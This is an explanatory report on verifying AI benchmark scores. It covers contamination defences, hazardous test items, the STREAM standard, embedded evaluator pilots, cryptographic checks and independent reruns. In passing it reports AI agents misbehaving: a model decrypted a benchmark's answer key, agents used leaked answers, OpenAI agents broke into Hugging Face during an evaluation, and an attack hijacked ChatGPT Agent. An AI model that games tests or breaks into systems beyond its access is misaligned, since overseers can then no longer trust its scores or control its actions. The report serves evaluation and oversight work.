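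Anthropic made small corrections to the model's scores when it revised its system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards, and flagged more cases of what it called unintended solutions. For a single agent, it marked three more answers as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a group of agents working together, it flagged 11 answers, blocked the leaked material and ran those problems again. The agents still solved eight of them, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points. The rerun gives a better estimate of what the agents could do unaided, but Anthropic could do it only because it had the transcripts and could still run the model.

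Owners of benchmarks for web-searching agents can't rely on a public key. They can keep the answers on a private server that returns only a score, or check transcripts for visits to known copies. The server has to limit submissions, because a developer could otherwise work out short answers by trial and error.

### Dated, replaced and generated items

Owners can also use items that are too new for a model to have learned. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records the date of each, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. LiveBench regularly replaces some of its questions and draws on recent material such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. Both publish items, so readers can check the questions and answers. The protection lasts only until the next generation of models, and it doesn't cover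 an agent that can search the web. It can also fail immediately if a new question repeats an old one, as exam and contest questions often do.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a test made up of 68 Erdős problems that had no known solutions as of August 2026. Once solutions start to appear in training data, Epoch AI plans to keep the test fair by dropping every problem solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

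The filter removes exactly the problems that have turned out to be solvable. Seventeen have been solved so far, so 51 would remain for testing a future model trained on everything written to date. No earlier model has solved any of those 51, so every earlier model would score zero. The filtered test could show that the new model had surpassed its predecessors, but not how the predecessors compared with one another.

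Generated variants are another way to get fresh items. A program takes a template such as "A shop sells $a$ pens at $b$ pence each and gives a discount of $c$ pence. What is the total?", fills in random numbers and calculates the answer $ab - c$. Memorising the answer to one version doesn't help a model answer the next. But a model can still memorise the method by practising on thousands of versions, and may then fail when the wording changes. The template's author also has to exclude faulty cases, such as a discount larger than the price.

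If the owner publishes the generator, readers can check it thoroughly, but developers can use it to produce unlimited training material. If the owner keeps it secret, readers can check only samples, and developers may still be able to write their own generator because the published examples reveal the pattern. The winners of ARC Prize's 2025 competition relied heavily on synthetic tasks, which the rules allowed, and reached 24% on the private set.

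MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, produces new items from existing software. An agent gets a program's documentation and a copy that it can run but not read, and it has to write a new program that behaves identically. Tom Adamczewski, who leads the work, said on an Epoch AI podcast that the programs could range from ten lines of code to tens of millions. The evaluator can mark the work automatically by comparing the two programs' outputs. But if a program's source code is public, a model may have learned it in training, which would give the model part of the answer to a new item.

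Owners have less reason to keep an item secret once they have replaced it. Publishing retired items lets outsiders look for wrong answer keys and recalculate old scores, as Zhang and colleagues intended with GSM1k. But if 42% of the items in a secret test have errors, as in the first version of FrontierMath, and nobody finds them until the test is retired, readers will have relied on its scores the whole time it was in use. Retired items also show developers what the next set will look like, a weakness ARC Prize found in its own private tasks.

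### Cost and comparability

Every form of renewal except automatic generation requires people to keep writing and checking items. ARC Prize set up a small game studio for ARC-AGI-3 and had ten members of the public try each game. That makes 1,350 first attempts for the 135 games in the final sets, not counting the games it rejected.

The interviewer on the Epoch AI podcast said that some new benchmarks cost millions of dollars and that most are now saturated within months, meaning the best models reach the top of the scale. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, was more optimistic. He cited GPQA, which paid many experts to review one another's questions and in his view lasted about two years. He suggested building smaller benchmarks faster and releasing a few hard items early to see whether models can already solve them. Adamczewski guessed that AI tools make his own development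 work about twice as fast, but stressed his uncertainty. Small benchmarks are cheaper to replace, but they have the wide error bars described earlier and leave few items to hold out.

Replacing items also means that new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. In February 2026, Land's system led ARC-AGI-2 with 72.9%. In March, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The top score dropped because the new test was much harder and of a different kind. Smaller changes are more misleading because readers may not notice them. If the questions in a regularly updated benchmark become slightly harder each time, steady progress can look like stagnation.

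The most reliable way to compare scores from different years' test sets is to run some older models on the new items. Suppose model A scored 70% on last year's set and model B scores 65% on this year's. If A gets 55% on the new set, B is ten points better on the same items. This isn't possible if A's developer has withdrawn it, which happens often with commercial models.

Owners can instead carry some items over from one set to the next. If 50 of 200 items stay the same, the scores on those 50 can be used to compare results across years. These shared items have been in use the longest, so developers have had the most opportunity to see them. The owner should check whether models are improving faster on the shared items than on the new ones. If they are, exposure is a likely cause, and comparisons based on the shared items will overstate progress.

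| Arrangement | How it works | Exposure it prevents | What readers can check | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, semi-private and private sets | Official scores come from unpublished items; contracts forbid API providers to keep them | Training on the scored items; looking them up online | Testing code and public-set results, but not the scored items | Training on similar public tasks; a retention policy that blocked a test |
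| Items held out from a sponsor | The sponsor sees most items but not the solutions to the rest | Training on the held-out solutions | Prompt, code and a few sample items; the gap between seen and held-out scores | The set was not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score; it is too small to detect modest leaks |
| Canary strings | A unique marker lets developers filter out test files | Accidental training, if developers filter | Everything | Models reproduced BIG-bench's string and some of its code |
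| Encryption and licences | Scrambled files with a public key; a ban on sharing decrypted copies | Accidental crawling | Everything, after decryption | Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted BrowseComp's answers |
| Dated or replaced items | Models face only items newer than their training data | Training on the items, until the next models | Everything once published | Old and new scores aren't directly comparable; date filters can remove every solved problem |
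| Generated variants | A program fills templates with new details | Memorised answers | Everything if the generator is public; otherwise samples | Developers can generate similar items for training |
| Publication after retirement | Items stay secret while in use | Training on the items while they count | Old items and scores, after a delay | Faults can stay hidden while the items are in use |

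## Checking results whose methods cannot be published

Publishing a retired test is safe only if its items are harmless. A question about making a pathogen more dangerous is still dangerous to publish after the benchmark has closed. Tests of biological, chemical and cyber capabilities can contain knowledge that would help an attacker, so their owners keep some of the material secret even if other researchers would find it useful. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. They test models long before release, and the test records can reveal training methods, unreleased products and customers' data.

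### Hazardous items and hazardous results

A test item is hazardous if its question or answer contains dangerous knowledge, such as the steps for growing a particular pathogen, regardless of how well any model does on it. A result is hazardous if knowing it would help an attacker. For example, questions about ordinary laboratory mistakes may be harmless, but an attacker could learn which model to use, and how, from a report that one model answers them better than most virologists and that a certain prompt gets past its refusals.

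If only the test questions are hazardous, the evaluator can withhold them and still publish the score, the number of questions and most of the method. If the result itself is hazardous, hiding the questions doesn't help, and the evaluator has to withhold the prompts that produced the result, give only a rough result such as "above the expert average", or delay publication.

Delaying publication works best in cybersecurity, because the owner of vulnerable software can repair it in the meantime. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the combined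 attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI could publish that figure and the type of attack within months. In biology, such a quick repair is seldom possible, so waiting a year does little to make a dangerous protocol safe to publish.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, from 2025, is a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its eight authors consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups:

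| Group | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and the threat it bears on; which scores would show that the capability is present or absent; an example item with an answer |
| Test construction and scoring | Number and format of items; how the answer key was made and checked; who or what graded the answers, and how reliably |
| Elicitation | Exact model version; safeguards active during the test; prompts, tools and other techniques |
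| Performance | Mean or maximum score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Human scores and how the people were recruited, or a reason for having none and another comparison |
| Interpretation, once per report | The overall conclusion; what evidence would have changed it; predictions; time allowed for review before release; disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so no single test has to meet all 28. Most criteria give half a point for meeting a minimum and a full point for meeting a fuller version. A developer that ran only part of a longer test gets half a point for reporting how many items it used, and the other half for reporting the size of the original test and how it chose the items. All the information has to be in the report itself, so a human baseline in the benchmark's original paper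 doesn't count.

The criterion on thresholds is the most useful for judging risk. In STREAM's sample answer, a developer preregisters that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has them, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work. An easy test can give better evidence that a capability is absent than that it is present.

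A developer can show an example item safely by redacting it. STREAM's own sample, about modifying a pathogen, leaves out the pathogen, the trait to be changed and the procedure. Readers can still see what a good answer has to cover, that the missing steps run to about 600 words, and that the item is of roughly average difficulty.

If redaction isn't enough, the developer can leave a detail out without losing points, as long as it gives the detail to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. The report also has to confirm that the developer shared this specific information.

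The value of such a statement depends on what the third party did. "We reviewed the evaluation" could mean that someone read a slide deck. An institute might instead state that it read all 120 test items, reran 30 of them, found two wrong answer keys, and had no access to the model without its safeguards. Readers still couldn't check the test themselves, but they would know what the institute had and hadn't checked.

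STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a developer can get full marks for a badly designed test if the report gives readers enough detail to see its faults.

### How three model reports compare with the standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because these reports were among the most detailed at the time.

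For any one test, Claude Opus 4's report fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 criteria. It gave a threshold for each benchmark and included human scores for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which tests troubleshooting of laboratory protocols. But it gave no labelled confidence intervals for the model's VCT score. It also reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers can't tell whether the questions called for recalling facts or for planning. Readers can still use the number of questions to estimate the uncertainty in a score. For example, a score of 70% on 33 questions has a standard error of eight percentage points.

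The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19. It gave confidence intervals for VCT but compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher on three of the six tests and possibly matched the experts on the others. The VCT comparison favors Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of that test.

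Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each partly met by at least one report, so developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. No report met the other seven. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the evidence that would have led to a different conclusion about the model's capabilities. Elicitation is harder to publish than the others because the details may help attackers or have commercial value. Reed and colleagues suggest giving these details in full to a third party that can confirm the developer followed good practice.

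All three of the study's authors had helped write STREAM, and the grading took some judgement, though they let the developers comment before settling the marks. The reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard did, so the results show what developers chose to include without it. Developers have released many models since then, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

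### Government institutes and private evaluators

A third party that makes a statement about a result must be competent and free to disagree with the developer. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements with developers. They are better placed than a private firm to handle dangerous material, and their funding doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. However, they can lose access to a developer's models if it leaves the agreement.

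NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that private evaluators have less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. An evaluator that wants more work from a company has a reason not to offend it.

Outside evaluators have mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final model couldn't have caught it. The risk also depends on how a company monitors and controls its models, which an evaluator can't see through an API.

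An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its systems, records and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the pledge with "employee-like access". GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from the same month, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also argues that embedding allows deeper access under tighter security, because sensitive material doesn't have to leave the building.

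### The terms of OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced its arrangements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work mostly concerns whether models follow their developer's intentions and whether safeguards would detect it if they didn't, so it won't directly verify a score on a biology test. OpenAI's wider plan also includes capability tests. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists chemical, biological and cyber capabilities among the subjects that OpenAI said in September it would open to third parties.

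The pilots are also the best available evidence of what a developer will agree to. A useful yardstick is AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, published two months earlier. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives enough detail for a comparison:

| | Conditions in the open letter | Transluce's pilot |
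|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff who do similar assessments | Six weeks with selected models, tests, transcripts and documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Payment | Nothing that depends on the findings | No payment; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Editorial control | Full | Transluce's, subject to redactions |
| Redactions | Temporary, and only to protect critical interests such as security or privacy | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
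| Publication | Findings and evidence | No results on internal-only models |
| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Full report goes to the board's safety committee, which Transluce can also approach directly |

The pilot meets the conditions on payment and contact with the board but not those on access and publication. Transluce says its access isn't "employee-like". Several of its leaders, including its chief executive, had signed the letter in a personal capacity, so they accepted terms below a minimum they had endorsed. They call the pilot a first step and plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the details aren't settled. That plan could make an evaluator more cautious about antagonising its host, even if the host isn't paying it.

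Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This is an important safeguard because readers can, for example, give less weight to a claim if OpenAI declined to show the transcripts behind it.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may say so. This restriction on employee information protects OpenAI from the publication of rumours, but it also gives the company some control over what Apollo can report from its staff.

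Staff access drew the sharpest criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo needs approval for substantive conversations with staff who aren't on an agreed list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

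OpenAI justifies limits on grounds of law, security and intellectual property. Much of this is reasonable, and the open letter accepts redactions for security, privacy, customers' data and trade secrets. The disagreement is over who decides what to redact. A developer can describe almost any internal record as intellectual property, including one that shows a failed safety test. If a neutral party ruled on disputed redactions, the developer could protect its secrets without deciding for itself what counts as a secret. Transluce can take disputes to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee, which is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of the same organisation.

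### Access is not yet evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a further objection in its title. An evaluator with full access may still establish little if it lacks time to examine the material, a clear claim to test or a method that can test it.

Two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One investigator wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but these admissions come from the investigators. Access to more files would have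 made this problem worse unless the investigators also had more people or better tools to read them.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from specific claims by the developer and try to verify or refute them. For a capability test, the claim might be "Without safeguards, this model scores below the undergraduate average on our biology test." An evaluator then knows to check the test questions, the human baseline and whether the safeguards were off, and to try stronger elicitation. If the evaluator lacks access to check one of these, it can say which part of the claim remains unproven.

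### Committing to a secret with a hash

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust outside evaluators. The simplest tool is the hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown long file from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

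An evaluator can therefore commit to a test without showing it. It combines the file $m$ with a long random number $r$ and publishes

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that one follows the other. After the test, the evaluator gives $r$ and $m$ to an auditor, who recalculates $c$. If it matches, the evaluator hasn't changed the file since publishing the hash. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, anyone could find a committed multiple-choice answer by hashing A, B, C and D.

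Publishing a separate hash for each test item lets the owner reveal some items and keep the rest secret. Suppose the owner of a 300-item biology test publishes the hashes, and an outsider then picks 30 items at random for a cleared auditor to read. If 10% of the items are faulty, the auditor has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one. The owner can't replace the faulty items after learning which ones the auditor will read.

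A matching hash doesn't show that the evaluator used the file. It also doesn't rule out that the evaluator committed to several plans and revealed only one.

### A private test on a private model

The owner of a secret test doesn't want to give the items to a developer, and the developer doesn't want to give its weights to the owner. Secure hardware can bring the two together. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. A test would go like this:

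1. The evaluator and the developer agree on a harness and inspect its code.
2. The processor loads the harness into the sealed area and calculates its hash.
3. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Both parties check the signature, which tells them that the agreed program is running on genuine hardware.
4. The evaluator sends the items and the developer sends the weights, each encrypted so that only the sealed program can read them.
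5. The harness runs the test, releases the score with hashes of the items and weights, and deletes everything else.

Running the test on a protected processor would let ARC Prize use its fully private tasks on commercial models. The processor does ordinary calculations, so the test should take far less computation than a cryptographic proof of the same run. But a leading model is too large for one chip, so every processor that handles the weights would need the same protection, as would the links between processors.

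Both parties have to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody can extract secrets by measuring the chip's power use or timing, which is a serious concern if the developer has the machine in its own building. The harness also must not leak the items through its output. A faulty one could reveal them a few words at a time in its error messages.

Secrecy also lowers the quality of the measurement. If the harness releases only a score, nobody can read the transcripts for signs of cheating. The parties could let a second program search the transcripts inside the sealed area, but they would have to decide beforehand what it should look for.

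Agent tests are harder to do this way because the tools, containers and target systems also have to run inside the sealed area, or the harness has to send information out of it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) explains that many such systems first turn the statement into an arithmetic circuit, which is a fixed sequence of operations such as additions and multiplications. The circuit $C$ takes a public input $x$ and a secret input $w$, called the witness. The prover shows that it knows a $w$ for which

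$$C(x, w) = 0$$

A toy model, for example, might multiply two numbers by two secret weights and add the results. The developer claims that the model outputs 16 for the public inputs 2 and 3. The circuit calculates $2w_1 + 3w_2 - 16$, which is zero for the developer's weights, 5 and 2. Many other pairs, such as 2 and 4, give zero too, so the proof must also show that the weights match a hash the developer published earlier.

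*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to benchmarks. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that can be checked without exchanging messages with whoever produced it. The developer fixes the model's weights, runs the model on public data and packages proofs of the outputs into a certificate that a model with those weights reached the stated accuracy or fairness score. A customer can check the certificate without seeing the weights or rerunning the benchmark.

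South and colleagues demonstrated the method on a range of real-world models and found that some needed more computing than others. The main obstacle is the size of language models. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so one with 100 billion weights does about 200 billion operations per token. A small classifier with a million weights, each used once, does about two million per input. Proving one token of the large model's output therefore involves as many operations as proving 100,000 of the classifier's decisions. If the large model writes 10,000 tokens for each of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, the proof has to account for about $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations. For an agent, the proof would also have to cover the tools and the tests, unless those were left to ordinary checks.

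The published outputs can also reveal information about the weights, and the zero-knowledge guarantee doesn't prevent this because it covers only what the proof adds to those outputs. If the toy model's developer also proves that the inputs 1 and 1 give 7, anyone can solve the two equations for the weights. A real model has far too many weights for a few scores to expose them.

South and colleagues' design keeps the model secret but uses a public test. A developer with its own hazardous test could make the items part of the secret input and publish only their hash. This doesn't work for an evaluator that wants to hide its items from the developer, because whoever makes the proof needs both the items and the weights. Secure hardware suits such an evaluator better.

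The certificate also doesn't show which model customers get, so a developer could certify one set of weights and serve another. To rule this out, the developer would have to prove that each reply it sold came from the certified weights, or let an auditor check the hash against the weights on its servers.

### A correct calculation on a poor test

A score supports a claim about risk only if the evaluator did the calculation as described, the test was a sound way to measure the capability, and the claim follows from the result.

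| Check | Calculation as stated | Sound test | Conclusion follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash published in advance | Shows only that the file is unchanged | No | No |
| Secure hardware | Yes, if nobody has broken the hardware | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for the committed weights | No | No |
| Outside evaluator | If it reran the test or checked the logs | If it examined the items and elicitation | If it reviewed the reasoning |

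OpenAI's o3 report shows why the last two columns matter. In it, o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on VCT, which suggested that o3 was no better at troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

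Nothing suggests that OpenAI miscalculated either of the original scores. A zero-knowledge proof would have confirmed both and left readers with the same wrong impression. STREAM would have helped more, because developers following it would explain how a change of format might affect the result. But SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so in April 2025 even a careful reader could only have suspected that scores on the easier version had reached their ceiling.

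## Independent reruns and the programmes that publish them

An outside organisation produced the better estimate of o3's virology skills by testing the model again. Few published results are checked this way. The Evaluation Cards audit by Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark combinations had results reported by only one party.

That figure probably overstates how rare reruns are, because the database behind it contains only results that someone has published and converted. A company that tests a model before buying it has little reason to share the result. Most of the unconfirmed scores, those with only one source, came from leaderboards and other third parties. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. Their unconfirmed claims are most common for agents, whose scores depend most on the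 setup.

The audit also found 181 cases in which at least two organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Reuel and colleagues give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all of the roughly 900 combinations of model and benchmark with more than one reporter. But the 181 cases can come from at most 181 of those combinations, and in the rest the organisations apparently had no metric in common, so their scores could not be compared. The 51.9% figure is therefore the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, although the sample is small and not random.

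### What a disagreement means

The 94 disagreements don't show that 94 claims were false, because two honest evaluators using different scaffolds could easily get scores that differ by more than the threshold. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points.

The threshold is also the same for every benchmark and ignores chance. Suppose it means five percentage points, and a model's chances of answering the questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in Miller's example. The average variance of a single answer is then 1/6, and the difference between two runs on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions has a standard error of

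$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1/6}{198}} \approx 0.041$$

or 4.1 points. The two runs will be more than five points apart about one time in five, even with an identical setup. On a test of 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.6 points, and chance can't explain a five-point gap.

Agreement doesn't prove honesty either. The developer in the earlier example, who published the best result from ten prompts, gained about three points, which is under the threshold. Two evaluators who use the same faulty answer key will also agree. A rerun can show whether the reported procedure produces the reported number, but only if the second evaluator knows the procedure. Most records omit basic settings, so that evaluator usually has to guess part of it.

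### Eight developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond

Epoch AI compared eight developers' claims with its own measurements on GPQA-Diamond, using the best model it had tested from each developer.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
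| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. Epoch AI found no evidence that developers raised their scores by sampling many answers to each question and submitting the most common one.

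The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations but can't detect small ones. It takes Epoch AI's score as the true value and its standard error as the normal spread, so Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.1 would have had to be 6.3 points above Epoch AI's to count as significant. Because both scores come from the same questions, a more sensitive test would use only the variation between runs, but that would require knowing how many runs each developer had averaged.

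Six of the seven developer-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight. This is at most weak evidence that developers choose slightly favourable settings.

Choosing one model per developer also leaves out a known mismatch. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with an uncertainty of three points. Epoch AI suspects that the settings differed, but it can't identify which ones because evaluators often don't report their prompts and temperatures.

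Independent scores can also be misleading. Three small models scored between 13% and 15% in Epoch AI's runs, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the scorer rejected answers that weren't in the required format.

GPQA-Diamond is easy to repeat because it needs no scaffold or execution environment, so close agreement on it is weak evidence about developers' scores on agent benchmarks.

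### o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated o3 with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored under 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April 2025 and put o3 at about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, suggests that the scores may differ because OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model in December, or because the number of problems in the benchmark had since changed. No model in the April results matched the December claim, and the best scored between 15% and 19%.

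Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 15-point gap. Even if each side had used only 200 problems, the gap would be about four times its standard error of 3.7 points.

A similar gap appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of the problems when given a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI's possible explanations for the gap. OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power during the test, or the two organisations may have used different sets of problems. Epoch AI added, "We lack full insight into their methods."

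The two sides' results also differed in how scores varied with difficulty. OpenAI's score on the hardest problems, over 28%, was close to its overall score, while Epoch AI found that o3-mini, at a medium effort setting, did much better on the easiest tier than on the two harder ones. A scaffold that helped equally on every problem wouldn't produce this difference, so either OpenAI's setup helped most with hard problems or the two problem sets differed in difficulty.

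Outsiders can't settle the question for either model, because they have neither OpenAI's scaffold nor most of the problems, and the December version of o3 was a prerelease model. The 25% score may be a correct measurement of a system different from the one customers received. For someone choosing a model in April 2025, the 10% score was more useful. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by publishing, with the December score, the model version, the computing budget and the list of problems.

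### A rerun with everything public

Reruns should be easiest when the model weights, code, items and original outputs are all public. Batzner and colleagues tested this with three older open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM. They converted the official records and their own into the Every Eval Ever format and matched items by a hash of the prompt and the first correct answer. They then checked whether each matched item had the same score in both sets of records.

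Of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, 39 could be compared. The other three used Entity-Matching, the product-matching test on which the same recipe had selected different items. HELM numbers items by their position in the list, so all 1,000 item numbers matched in the two sets of records, although none of the questions did. An analyst who matched items by number would have compared scores on different questions without noticing. Item identifiers prevent this error only if they depend on the item's content.

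Another mismatch came from a fault in the official results. On a synthetic reasoning test, Pythia's official outputs were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced text and earned some marks. The company that served Pythia for the official run had returned text, but each reply began with a line break. The harness treated a line break as the signal to stop, so it scored every reply as empty. The rerun avoided this problem by using a different program to serve the model.

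On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the official and new scores agreed on about 92% of items for all three models. Some disagreement was inevitable because the test uses a temperature of 1 and samples several short answers. If $p$ is the model's chance of success on an item, two independent runs agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Averaged over all items, with $\bar{p}$ as the mean of $p$, this is

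$$P(\text{agree}) = \bar{p}^2 + (1-\bar{p})^2 + 2\operatorname{Var}(p)$$

The variance term is there because a model usually succeeds twice on easy items and fails twice on hard ones. If a model had a 4% chance of success on every item, two runs would match on 92% of items, nearly always because both failed. With a 50% chance on every item, the runs would match on only half, although the average score over 1,000 items would hardly change between runs. The percentage of matching marks should therefore be reported with the average score.

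The WikiFact comparison was also uneven because the rerun saved five answers per item, while the official files contain only one, even though the official settings specified five. Batzner and colleagues consider the 92% consistent with random sampling, though they can't rule out some effect from the serving software.

Smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and Batzner and colleagues couldn't trace them to a single cause. But they could explain the largest mismatches because both sides had saved individual outputs. Average scores alone wouldn't have distinguished an empty reply from a wrong answer.

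### Why reruns are rare

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that HELM's first study, which tested 30 models on 42 scenarios, cost about $100,000 in computing. HAL, the agent leaderboard described earlier, spent $40,000 to run each combination once, so eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. Testing one agent on PaperBench, where it tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. Another research effort independently reproduced HAL-style results with 242 agent runs, which cost $46,000.

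Repeated runs are expensive, but they are more important for evaluating agents than for evaluating other systems. On tau-bench, a 60% success rate on one attempt can fall to 25% when the agent has to succeed on all eight attempts.

Evaluators can save money by running fewer items. For ordinary question tests, researchers have cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the best reduction is only 2 to 3.5 times, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. But a partial rerun can still expose a large discrepancy, because checking one suspicious claim takes less precision than ranking close competitors. If o3's true score under a given setup were 25%, its score on 100 randomly chosen FrontierMath problems would have a standard error of 4.3 points, so a result of 10% would be about 3.5 standard errors too low.

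Money doesn't make a rerun possible if the developer has withdrawn the model or replaced it under the same name. Ordinary software is much easier to restore. In the HELM rerun, Batzner and colleagues recovered the original Entity-Matching items by installing older versions of two data-processing packages, but they had no way to restore the servers of the company that had hosted Pythia.

A model with open weights can't be withdrawn, but the evaluator still has to find a reliable provider. Evaluations also take time. METR does roughly 1,000 runs to estimate a time horizon, which should take about a day in theory. But the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because tasks or infrastructure break and staff have to choose a scaffold and review suspicious runs.

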